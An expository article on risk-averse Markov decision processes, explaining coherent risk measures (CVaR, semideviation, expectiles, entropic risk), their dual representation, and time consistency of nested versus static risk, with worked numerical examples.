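# Dynamic coherent risk measures in Markov decision processes: convergence of policy iteration, Q-learning and policy gradients

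## What are Markov decision processes and coherent risk measures?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At every step, a decision maker sees the current state of a system, chooses an action and incurs a cost, and the system then moves at random to a next state. An inventory manager who orders stock each week without knowing the demand faces such a problem. The classical goal, dating to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, is to minimize the expected total cost.

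A coherent risk measure is a rule for turning a random cost into a single number, usually one that gives bad outcomes more weight than the average does. In the theory of dynamic coherent risk, such a measure replaces the expectation at every step of a Markov decision process. The question is then whether the algorithms that find the best course of action for the expected cost can also find the best one under the risk measure.

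### States, actions and values

The simplest Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ incurs a cost $c(s,a)$, and the system moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the past only through the current state and action. A cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, which keeps the infinite sum of costs finite. A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state.

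The value function of a policy is its expected discounted cost from each starting state. The Q-function is the same quantity when the first action is free and the policy takes over afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The lowest attainable value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

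$$V^*(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big\}.$$

In words, the best cost from $s$ is the immediate cost of the best action plus the discounted expected best cost from wherever that action leads. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that any policy which picks a minimising action in every state is optimal. No policy that randomises or remembers the whole history can beat it. (Grand-Clément maximises rewards, as much of the literature does. A reward is a negative cost, so the definitions carry over once the signs and the two tails of the distribution change places.)

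A three-state example from the same notes, restated in terms of costs, illustrates the recursion. From a start state, the system moves either to a good state with cost 0 or to a bad state with cost 1, and from both it returns to the start. If $q$ is the probability of the bad state, then $V(\text{start})=\gamma\,(q+\gamma V(\text{start}))$, so $V(\text{start})=\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an action with $q=0.2$ has a value of about 0.95 and one with $q=0.8$ has a value of about 3.79, so the first action is optimal.

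Three families of algorithms solve such problems when only the expected cost matters. Policy iteration computes the value function of the current policy, switches each state to the action with the lowest expected cost under those values, and repeats until no switch lowers the cost further. Q-learning does not require the transition probabilities. After each observed move from $s$ to $s'$, it shifts the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $c(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Policy gradient methods represent the policy as a function of adjustable parameters and change them in small steps that lower the expected cost.

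Policy gradient seems the least certain of these methods to find an optimal policy. A policy's value contains products of the probabilities it uses at successive steps, so it is not in general a convex function of the policy, and gradient descent might get stuck at a suboptimal one. For the expected cost, however, earlier work proved that under suitable conditions every stationary point, meaning every policy that no small permitted change improves to first order, is globally optimal. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds on these proofs.

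### What the average leaves out

The usual argument for minimising expected cost relies on the law of large numbers, because someone who faces the same decision many times does best on average this way. Ruszczyński and Shapiro point out that the first few results may still be very bad, and that a decision that was optimal on average does not help an investor who has already lost everything.

Even when there is no risk of ruin, people prefer some options to others with the same average. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a 5% chance of receiving 1000 with a certain 50. Both average 50, but most people take the certain 50. A similar comparison for costs is between a gamble $Z$, which costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and a certain cost of 1. Both have mean 1.

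The opposite extreme is to score $Z$ by its worst outcome, 10. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects that this score depends only on the worst outcome, however unlikely, and may leave the decision maker with no acceptable choice. For example, no building could meet a requirement to withstand every conceivable earthquake.

A common compromise is to score a random cost by its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, but this can rate one cost as riskier than another that is never lower. Suppose a cost is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. It never exceeds 10, so it should not be rated riskier than a guaranteed cost of 10. But its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 3, so its mean plus one standard deviation is 12, while the guaranteed cost scores only 10. The chance of paying nothing raises the score because the standard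 deviation counts deviations below the mean as well as above it.

### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four desirable properties of a risk measure and called any measure with all four "coherent". For random costs $X$ and $Y$ and a risk measure $\rho$, the properties are as follows, with reasons close to those that Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) give in terms of investments in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*.

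- Monotonicity: if $X\le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$. A cost that is never higher is not riskier. Mean plus standard deviation fails here.
- Convexity: $\rho(\lambda X+(1-\lambda)Y)\le\lambda\rho(X)+(1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Spreading a stake over two gambles does not add risk.
- Translation equivariance: $\rho(X+k)=\rho(X)+k$ for any constant $k$. A certain cost has no uncertainty in it, so it moves the score by exactly its own amount.
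- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda X)=\lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda\ge0$. Doubling a stake doubles its risk, and a change from dollars to cents changes nothing but the unit.

Convexity and homogeneity together give subadditivity, since $\rho(X+Y)=2\rho(\tfrac12X+\tfrac12Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. Two risks held together are never worse than the sum of the two held apart.

Value-at-risk fails here. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) describes it as the most common risk measure in banking and finance. Value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.15$, a single copy of $Z$ has a value-at-risk of 0, because it exceeds 0 with probability only 0.1. The sum of two independent copies exceeds 0 with probability 0.19, so its value-at-risk is 10. A second problem is that the value-at-risk of a single copy would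 still be 0 if the bad outcome of $Z$ cost 1000 instead of 10.

### CVaR, semideviation and expectiles

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) avoids both problems. At level $\alpha$, it is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It equals the expectation at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst-case cost as $\alpha$ shrinks to 0. For $Z$ at $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the tenth in which $Z$ is 10 and another tenth in which it is 0, so the CVaR is 5, while the mean is 1.

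Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that makes the measure easy to compute. With $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{t\in\mathbb{R}}\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

(Their own level is $1-\alpha$.) One can think of $t$ as a reserve set aside in advance, with every unit of cost above it charged at the higher rate $1/\alpha$. The expression in braces is convex in $t$, and the value-at-risk is one of its minimisers, so there is no need to find the worst fraction before averaging over it. For $Z$ at $\alpha=0.2$, the expression equals $t+5\cdot0.1\cdot(10-t)=5+t/2$ when $t$ is between 0 and 10, and $5-4t$ when $t$ is negative, so its minimum is 5, at $t=0$. When the distribution is available only through samples, a sample average can replace the expectation, and the calculation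 often becomes a linear program.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the cost has a continuous distribution, in which case CVaR is also the expected cost given that the cost exceeds the value-at-risk. This equality fails for a gamble like $Z$, whose distribution has jumps. At $\alpha=0.2$, $Z$ has a value-at-risk of 0 and a CVaR of 5, but its expected cost is 10 given a cost above 0 and 1 given a cost of at least 0. Most of the theory concerns finite MDPs, which produce cost distributions with such jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers these distributions, and CVaR remains coherent for them.

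The mean-upper-semideviation keeps the old idea of mean plus spread but counts only the spread above the mean:

$$\rho(X)=\mathbb{E}[X]+\kappa\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}X)_+^{\,p}\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1,\quad p\ge1.$$

Ruszczyński (2014), in *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization*, defines the semideviation for a general order $p$, while Tamar and colleagues use $p=2$. With $p=2$ and $\kappa=1$, the score of $Z$ is $1+\sqrt{8.1}\approx3.85$. The earlier counterexample to the standard deviation, a cost of 10 with probability 0.9, now scores about 9.95, just below the certain cost of 10, as monotonicity requires.

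Expectiles generalise the mean in a different way. The mean of $X$ is the number $y$ that minimises the expected squared error. The expectile at level $\tau$ minimises a lopsided version of it,

$$e_\tau(X)=\arg\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\,(X-y)_+^2+(1-\tau)\,(y-X)_+^2\big],$$

in which costs above $y$ count with weight $\tau$ and costs below it with weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau=1/2$ this is the mean again. Setting the derivative to zero for $Z$ gives $\tau\cdot0.1\,(10-y)=(1-\tau)\cdot0.9\,y$, and at $\tau=0.9$ the solution is $y=5$, which happens to match the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$.

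The level $\tau$ determines whether an expectile is coherent as well as how cautious it is. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) states that for losses the expectile is coherent when $1/2\le\tau<1$ and superadditive when $\tau\le1/2$. At $\tau=0.1$ the score of $Z$ is about 0.12, far below its mean, so the measure is risk-seeking. The range flips when outcomes are rewards, so Luo and Delage (2026) use levels below 1/2 for caution in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*. Reinforcement learning uses expectiles because Ziegel showed that they are the only elicitable measures among the coherent ones that depend only on the distribution of the cost. Elicitable means that they minimise an expected loss, so they can be learned from single samples.

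### Entropic risk is convex but not coherent

The oldest risk measure in this field is not on the coherent list. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace risk-sensitive MDPs to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson that used an exponential function of the total reward. For a cost $X$ and a parameter $\beta>0$, the entropic risk measure is

$$\rho(X)=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

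where the approximation holds for small $\beta$. It is still the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive dynamic decision making, mainly because the exponential is easy to handle.

The entropic risk is monotone, convex and translation equivariant, so it is a convex risk measure. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that it is not positively homogeneous. The approximation shows why, since doubling a cost doubles its mean but quadruples its variance. With $\beta=0.1$, the entropic risk of $Z$ is about 1.59, while that of $2Z$ is about 4.94, more than three times as much. This may be reasonable for someone whom a large loss would bankrupt. The drawback is that $\beta$ has units, so a value chosen for costs in dollars expresses a different attitude to risk when the costs are in cents.

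### Risk as a worst-case expectation

All coherent measures have one common form, and most of the later mathematics depends on it. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes $\omega$ with probabilities $P(\omega)$. A measure $\rho$ is coherent if and only if there is a convex, closed and bounded set $\mathcal{U}$ of weightings $\xi$ such that

$$\rho(X)=\max_{\xi\in\mathcal{U}}\;\sum_\omega P(\omega)\,\xi(\omega)\,X(\omega).$$

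Every weighting $\xi$ in $\mathcal{U}$ is non-negative and satisfies $\sum_\omega P(\omega)\xi(\omega)=1$, so $P(\omega)\xi(\omega)$ is a probability distribution. The set $\mathcal{U}$ is called the risk envelope, and the formula is called the dual representation of $\rho$. A coherent risk is thus the largest expected cost under any distribution that the envelope allows.

One half of the theorem, that every such maximum is a coherent risk measure, has a short proof. For a fixed $\xi$ the sum is linear in $X$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex and positively homogeneous. The maximum is monotone because the weights are non-negative. Adding a constant to $X$ adds the same constant to the maximum because the reweighted probabilities sum to 1. The other half, that every coherent risk measure can be written this way, needs convex duality. Ang, Sun and Yao call the theorem a classical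 result in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*.

Coherent measures therefore differ only in their envelopes. The expectation has the smallest possible one, the single weighting $\xi=1$. The worst-case measure admits every weighting. CVaR lies between them, with the condition

$$0\le\xi(\omega)\le\frac1\alpha ,$$

so no outcome may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was. The maximiser is simple to find: give the costliest outcomes the full weight $1/\alpha$ until the total probability reaches 1, and give the rest nothing. An outcome that sits exactly at the value-at-risk takes whatever is left over.

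For $Z$ at $\alpha=0.2$, the largest permitted weight is 5. Applying this weight to the bad outcome raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The harmless outcome, which is at the value-at-risk, has the remaining probability of 0.5, so its weight is 5/9 on its original 0.9. The worst-case expectation is $0.5\cdot10+0.5\cdot0=5$, which matches the results from averaging over the worst fifth and minimising over $t$.

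The semideviation fits the same scheme, which explains the limit on $\kappa$. For $p=1$, the worst-case weighting adds $\kappa$ to the weight of every outcome above the mean, then subtracts a constant from all weights so the probabilities still add to 1. With $\kappa=1$, the bad outcome of $Z$ gets weight 1.9 and the harmless one 0.9, for a score of 1.9. With a much larger $\kappa$, the harmless outcome would have a negative weight, and monotonicity would fail.

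Entropic risk has a dual form too, but with a penalty in place of an envelope. In Grand-Clément's account, restated for costs, it is the maximum over all distributions $P'$ that give no probability to outcomes impossible under $P$ of

$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}[X]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P',P),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $P'$ departs from $P$. When the stakes double, the expected cost doubles and the penalty for a given distortion stays the same, so a more extreme distortion becomes worthwhile. An envelope is a fixed limit on the distortion, whatever the stakes.

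In an MDP the uncertain outcome is the next state, so the weights change the transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ to $P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')$. A decision maker who applies a coherent measure at every step plans as if the system followed these reweighted transitions, which make high-cost next states more likely than they really are.

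## Why apply risk at every step instead of to the total cost?

Applying a coherent risk measure at every step of a Markov decision process ensures that a plan that is optimal today is still optimal tomorrow, and that a Bellman equation holds on the original states. Applying the measure once, to the total cost, is more obvious but doesn't guarantee either property. The two approaches give different numbers, and the per-step number is harder to explain. A manager who asks for the average cost over the worst 5% of futures, for example, wants the measure applied to the total cost.

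### Two ways to measure the risk of a trajectory

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$ and $T$ the last step. Static risk applies a measure $\rho$ once, to the discounted total:

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\Big).$$

Nested risk applies a measure at every step, to the next cost plus the risk-adjusted future:

$$c_0+\gamma\,\rho_0\Big(c_1+\gamma\,\rho_1\big(c_2+\dots+\gamma\,\rho_{T-1}(c_T)\big)\Big).$$

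Here $\rho_t$ uses the probabilities given everything the decision maker has seen up to time $t$, so its result is one number for each possible history. Working from the inside out, we first compute the risk of the last cost as seen one step earlier. We then add the cost before it, compute the risk of that sum, and continue back to the start.

*Conditional Risk Mappings* (Ruszczyński and Shapiro, 2005) sets out axioms for the one-step measures $\rho_t$. Monotonicity and convexity carry over unchanged. Translation equivariance becomes stronger, because any amount the decision maker knows at time $t$ can be moved outside $\rho_t$, even if it was uncertain earlier. Conditional expectation and a conditional version of CVaR satisfy all these axioms.

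If every $\rho$ is an expectation, the two formulas agree, because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. This fails for CVaR. For example, averaging the worst half of outcomes in each state, and then the worst half of those averages, generally gives a different result from averaging the worst half of all outcomes.

### A plan that static CVaR reverses

A small decision tree shows what can go wrong with static risk. There is no discounting, and $\alpha=0.5$, so CVaR is the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. A fair coin flip determines whether the decision maker enters branch 1 or branch 2. Branch 2 has a sure cost of 1. In branch 1, the decision maker chooses between a sure cost of 0.9 and a gamble that costs 2 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

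Suppose first that the decision maker has reached branch 1 and applies CVaR to the remaining cost. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes contains probability 0.2 of a cost of 2 and probability 0.3 of a cost of 0. The gamble's CVaR is $0.2\cdot2/0.5=0.8$, which is better than 0.9.

Now suppose that the decision maker plans before the coin falls and applies CVaR to the total cost. With the sure cost, the total is 0.9 or 1, and it is 1 in the worst half of cases, so the CVaR is 1. With the gamble, the total is 2 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.4. The CVaR is then $(0.1\cdot2+0.4\cdot1)/0.5=1.2$, so the sure cost is better.

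| Choice in branch 1 | CVaR on arrival in branch 1 | Static CVaR from the start | Nested CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost of 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gamble | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A decision maker who uses static CVaR therefore plans to choose the sure cost but takes the gamble on reaching branch 1, even though the plan already accounted for both outcomes of the coin toss.

The dual representation explains the reversal. The worst-case distribution that gives the value of 1.2 raises the probability of the outcome 2 from 0.1 to 0.2 and the probability of branch 2 from 0.5 to 0.8. It assigns zero probability to the harmless result of the gamble, so anyone who reaches branch 1 and gambles is certain to lose. CVaR at the same level, applied on arrival at branch 1, only doubles the probability of losing, from 0.2 to 0.4.

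The choice in branch 1 also depends on costs in a branch that can no longer occur. If branch 2 cost nothing instead of 1, static CVaR from the start would be 0.4 with the gamble and 0.9 with the sure cost, so the gamble would be the better plan. Whether this dependence is a fault is debatable, since someone who cares about the distribution of the total cost has a reason to consider all of it. But the dependence means that the current state does not contain enough information for the decision.

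Nested CVaR first replaces branch 1 with its own risk, which is 0.8 with the gamble and 0.9 without it, and then takes the CVaR of the coin flip. Branch 2 is the worse half of the coin flip in both cases, so both plans have a nested CVaR of 1.0. The gamble is therefore optimal from the start as well as on arrival at branch 1, although the plans tie from the start because CVaR depends only on the worse half. If the one-step measure is instead the average of the mean and CVaR, the risk from the start is 0.9 with the gamble and 0.975 with the sure cost, and the gamble is strictly better at both times.

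### From time consistency to the nested form

The property that static CVaR lacks in this example is time consistency. If one future is judged at least as risky as another from every later state, and the costs until then are equal, it should be judged so today. To state this formally, write $\rho_{t,T}(Z_t,\dots,Z_T)$, or $\rho_{t,T}(Z)$ for short, for the risk, assessed at time $t$, of the costs from $t$ to $T$. Then $\rho$ is time-consistent if, for any two cost sequences $Z$ and $W$ and any time $t<T$,

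$$Z_t=W_t\ \text{ and }\ \rho_{t+1,T}(Z)\le\rho_{t+1,T}(W)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\rho_{t,T}(Z)\le\rho_{t,T}(W).$$

The second condition on the left must hold after every possible history. In the tree, let $Z$ be the costs with the gamble and $W$ those with the sure cost. One step later, $Z$ is no riskier than $W$ in either branch ($0.8\le0.9$ and $1\le1$), but static CVaR at the start is 1.2 for $Z$ and 1.0 for $W$.

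This definition of time consistency, one of several, comes from *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (Ruszczyński, 2010), which introduced nested risk to MDPs. It is also called strong time consistency (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024, *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*). It implies the nested form under only two other conditions: translation equivariance, meaning $\rho_{t,T}(Z_t,Z_{t+1},\dots)=Z_t+\rho_{t,T}(0,Z_{t+1},\dots)$, and the convention that a sequence of zeros has zero risk.

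The derivation takes a few lines. Let

$$R=\rho_{t+1,T}(Z_{t+1},\dots,Z_T)$$

be the risk of the future as the decision maker will assess it at time $t+1$. Compare two futures: the real one, $(Z_{t+1},\dots,Z_T)$, and a simple one, $(R,0,\dots,0)$, in which the decision maker pays the amount $R$ at time $t+1$ and nothing afterwards. By translation equivariance, the risk of the simple future at time $t+1$ is $R$ plus the risk of a sequence of zeros, which is just $R$. The two futures are therefore equally risky after every history up to $t+1$. Time consistency, applied once in each direction, makes them equally risky at time $t$ too:

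$$\rho_{t,T}(0,Z_{t+1},\dots,Z_T)=\rho_{t,T}(0,R,0,\dots,0).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $R$, so it defines a one-step measure $\rho_t(R)$. Adding back the current cost gives

$$\rho_{t,T}(Z_t,\dots,Z_T)=Z_t+\rho_t\big(\rho_{t+1,T}(Z_{t+1},\dots,Z_T)\big).$$

Repeating the step from $t=0$ to the end gives the nested formula. Conversely, if risk has this recursive form and every $\rho_t$ is monotone, then a future with lower risk at $t+1$ also has lower risk at $t$.

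*Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (Fan and Ruszczyński, 2014) restates this equivalence and credits it to the 2010 paper. The equivalence does not require convexity or positive homogeneity. These are additional choices about the one-step measures, and Ruszczyński and Shapiro show that composing the measures preserves both properties.

They also show that nested risk is itself a risk measure of the total cost. A cost that the decision maker knows at time $t$ can move inside $\rho_t$ by translation equivariance. Moving every cost inward in this way gives, without discounting,

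$$c_0+\rho_0\big(c_1+\rho_1(c_2+\cdots)\big)=(\rho_0\circ\rho_1\circ\dots\circ\rho_{T-1})(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_T).$$

Static and nested risk measures both evaluate the total cost. Static CVaR depends only on the distribution of that total, while the nested measure also depends on the order in which the uncertainty resolves.

Entropic risk is an exception because its static and nested forms agree. Each exponential cancels the logarithm nested inside it, leaving an expectation of $e^{\beta\cdot\text{total}}$, so the rule about averages of averages applies. With discounting, the form is still nested, but the parameter at step $t$ shrinks to $\beta\gamma^t$. Under mild technical conditions, the only time-consistent measures that depend solely on the distribution of the total are entropic risk and its limits, the expectation and the worst case. Entropic risk with a finite positive parameter is not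 coherent. A coherent measure between the expectation and the worst case therefore cannot both be time-consistent and depend only on the distribution of the total.

### What the Markov assumption adds

A time-consistent problem can still be hard to solve, because the one-step measure $\rho_t$ in the derivation may depend arbitrarily on the entire history. For example, a decision maker could use CVaR at level 0.5 after a good first year and at level 0.05 after a bad one, and still be time-consistent. An algorithm would then have to store a value for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time.

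Ruszczyński therefore postulated in 2010 that the one-step risk depends on the past only through the current state. In a state $s$ with action $a$, it is a function of three things: the state itself, the transition probabilities $P(\cdot|s,a)$ and the values of the possible next states. For a finite horizon, the lowest nested risk then satisfies

$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big\{c_t(s,a)+\sigma_t\big(s,P(\cdot|s,a),V_{t+1}\big)\Big\},$$

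where $\sigma_t$ is the one-step measure. If $\sigma_t$ is the expectation, this is the classical recursion. For nested CVaR, it is the CVaR of the next state's value under the probabilities $P(\cdot|s,a)$, and the level $\alpha$ may vary with the time and the current state.

Fan and Ruszczyński later conceded that this construction had "appeared somewhat arbitrary" and derived it from a stronger form of time consistency. The original condition compares two futures state by state, whereas the stronger one compares the distributions of their risk at the next step. If the first future is no more likely than the second to exceed any given level of risk, then its risk today must be no higher. Under this condition, the one-step measure can depend on the next state only through the probability of each level of risk.

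One of their examples shows why the stronger condition matters for control. Consider a measure that always returns the value of one fixed next state $x_1$, whatever its probability. This measure is coherent, and nesting it is time-consistent in the original sense. Let $x_1$ have probability 1/3 and $x_2$ probability 2/3. A future with risk 3 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$ scores 3, while a future with risk 2 in $x_1$ and 4 in $x_2$ scores 2, although the second is worse by any reasonable comparison of the distributions. Actions influence the future by changing these probabilities, so a measure that ignores them is useless for choosing actions.

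The last assumption is the Markov property, which means that under a policy that depends only on the current state, two histories ending in the same state have the same future risk. Given the stronger form of time consistency, Fan and Ruszczyński prove that this holds exactly when $\sigma_t$ depends on the history only through the current state. They also show, under continuity conditions that always hold for finitely many states and actions, that the recursion above gives the lowest nested risk among all policies, including those that use the whole history, and that a policy based on the current state alone attains it.

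In the discounted infinite-horizon problem, the same one-step risk measure applies at every step, and the value of a policy $\pi$ that picks one action per state satisfies $V^\pi(s)=c(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,\rho_{s,\pi(s)}(V^\pi)$. The right-hand side is the risk-averse Bellman operator, which the algorithms in the following sections use.

### Nested risk can be higher or lower than static risk

Measuring risk at every step can be less cautious than measuring the risk of the total cost. In the tree above, nested CVaR with the gamble is 1.0 and static CVaR is 1.2, so nested risk is not always an upper bound on static risk.

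Nested CVaR can also be larger than static CVaR. Suppose the decision maker tosses two fair coins in turn and pays 1 only if both land tails. The probability of paying is 0.25, so static CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is $0.25/0.5=0.5$. Nested CVaR starts with the risk that remains after the first toss. If the first coin lands tails, the decision maker will pay 1 with probability 0.5, so the average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 1. If it lands heads, the remaining risk is 0. Before the first toss, the remaining risk is therefore 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the average over the worst half is again 1. Nested CVaR is thus 1, which is twice static CVaR and equal to the worst possible cost.

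Both results follow from the limits on reweighting. Nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ can double the probability of an outcome at each step. Over two steps it can multiply the probability of a path by 4, which raises the probability of two bad coins from 0.25 to 1. Static CVaR can at most double the probability of a whole path, but it does not limit the reweighting at each step separately. In the tree, it lowers the probability of branch 1 from 0.5 to 0.2 and doubles the probability of the path on which the gamble fails, from 0.1 to 0.2. The probability of failure within branch 1 therefore rises from 0.2 to 1, a factor of 5, which exceeds nested CVaR's limit of 2 per step.

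This reasoning also shows that, over $n$ random steps, nested CVaR at level $\alpha$ never exceeds static CVaR at the much stricter level $\alpha^n$, because it multiplies the probability of any path by at most $\alpha^{-n}$. Likewise, nested CVaR at the milder level $\alpha^{1/n}$ multiplies path probabilities by at most $1/\alpha$, so it never exceeds static CVaR at level $\alpha$. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) study when a nested or static measure always dominates the other, and how closely nested measures can approximate a static one from above or below. They prove that testing for domination is NP-hard in general, even for measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, so there is probably no efficient test that works for every pair.

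### Objections to nesting

The main complaint about nested risk is that few people can say what the number means. The decision maker has to choose a one-step risk measure for every period and state, and the composition of these measures matches no familiar statistic of the total cost. For example, if each step's measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes, the result over two steps is the average of the worst half of those averages, which a manager would not write into a contract as a target. Haskell and colleagues cite earlier work according to which nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, and do not correspond to what decision makers understand by risk over time.

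*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) offers an answer from robust control. Because a coherent measure is a worst-case expectation, nesting gives the largest expected total cost that an opponent could cause by choosing new transition probabilities within the envelope at every step. For the two coins, the opponent can double the probability of a bad result at each toss, from 0.5 to 1, and the expected cost against this opponent is 1. This number is useful to someone who distrusts the model's transition probabilities in each state separately, but not to someone who trusts the model and wants to limit the worst 5% of totals, which is a question of static risk.

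Caution can also compound as the horizon grows. Suppose that the decision maker pays 1 only if ten fair coin flips in a row go badly, which has probability 1 in 1,024. Static CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is about 0.002, but nested CVaR is still 1, as it would be for a hundred flips. Haskell and colleagues also cite a demonstration that nested measures can assess risk too conservatively.

The extreme result depends on the choice of level and risk measure. If each of the ten steps uses the level $0.5^{1/10}\approx0.93$, nested CVaR for the ten coins equals the static value of 0.002. Another option is a weighted average of the expectation and CVaR, which Ruszczyński and Shapiro analyse as a conditional risk mapping. With equal weights and $\alpha=0.5$, each further coin multiplies the risk by 0.75, so ten coins give about 0.056. That is still 58 times the true probability, but the risk falls as the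 event becomes rarer. Expected conditional risk measures apply the risk measure only to each step's own cost and take an ordinary expectation over the past, so distortions do not multiply.

A related objection is that the result depends on how the model divides time into steps. If the decision maker learns the results of the two coins together, there is only one random step, and nested CVaR is 0.5. If the results arrive one after the other, nested CVaR is 1. The cost has the same distribution in both cases, and there is no decision to make between the two results. Daily and weekly models of the same system can therefore recommend different policies if they use the same $\alpha$.

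This objection has no complete answer. In many problems, the dates when the decision maker can act determine the steps, and the CVaR level can then be specified per step, like a monthly or yearly discount factor. But unlike a discount factor, a CVaR level cannot be converted exactly from one step length to another. In the two-coin example, a level of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ per step restores the static value of 0.5, but in the tree with the gamble, the same level gives a nested CVaR of about 0.87, well below the static 1.2.

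Static risk can be defended against the charge of inconsistency if the decision maker commits to a policy. The reversal in the tree occurs only if the decision maker recalculates in branch 1. Someone who fixes the policy at the start and cannot deviate from it will incur the sure cost as planned. Haskell and colleagues report the argument that such pre-committed formulations are easier to specify and closer to a decision maker's own sense of whether the final outcome is acceptable. Commitment has little downside for a controller that executes a fixed program, but it is less plausible for a fund or a government whose managers will review the plan every year.

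### What static risk requires instead

A decision maker who will commit to a plan must still find one, and the ordinary Bellman equation does not apply to static risk. The best action in a state can depend on the cost accumulated so far, because that determines whether a further loss would put the total in the worst fraction of outcomes. The policy therefore needs the history or some summary of it.

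The formula for CVaR as a minimum over a threshold shows which summary suffices. For a fixed threshold $\theta$, the quantity to minimise is the expectation of $f_\theta(X)=\theta+\frac1\alpha(X-\theta)_+$, a nonlinear function of the total cost $X$. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, turn it into an ordinary MDP by adding the accumulated cost $x$ to the state and charging

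$$\tilde c(s,x,a)=f_\theta\big(x+c(s,a)\big)-f_\theta(x)$$

at every step. When these charges are added up along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and $f_\theta(X)-f_\theta(0)$ remains. Standard dynamic programming solves the enlarged problem for each $\theta$, and an outer search finds the best $\theta$. The resulting optimal policy does not randomise, and it depends on the history only through the accumulated cost. (Their method covers finite horizons without discounting and also works for other static measures that are minima of expectations.)

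In the tree, $\theta=1$ is an optimal threshold at the start. With this threshold, the expected charge in branch 1 is 1 for the sure cost and $1+2\cdot0.2\cdot1=1.4$ for the gamble, counting $f_\theta(0)$, so the decision maker pays the sure cost. Following the original plan means keeping this threshold. Someone who recalculates on arrival instead chooses a new threshold, which is 0 for the gamble, and the gamble's score drops to 0.8.

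The drawback is the size of the enlarged state. The accumulated cost is a real number, so even a small MDP can have very many enlarged states, and practical algorithms usually have to work on a grid. A second approach, which adds the current risk level to the state, looked more convenient because the level always lies between 0 and 1. Pflug and Pichler had shown how CVaR splits at the first random step. If state $s$ has probability $p_s$, then

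$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{\zeta}\sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(X\,|\,s),$$

where $\zeta$ ranges over the probability distributions with $\zeta_s\le p_s/\alpha$. In the tree with the gamble, the maximum is at $\zeta_1=0.2$, and the level that applies in branch 1 is $0.5\cdot0.2/0.5=0.2$ instead of 0.5. At that level the gamble has a CVaR of 2, which is the certain loss found above.

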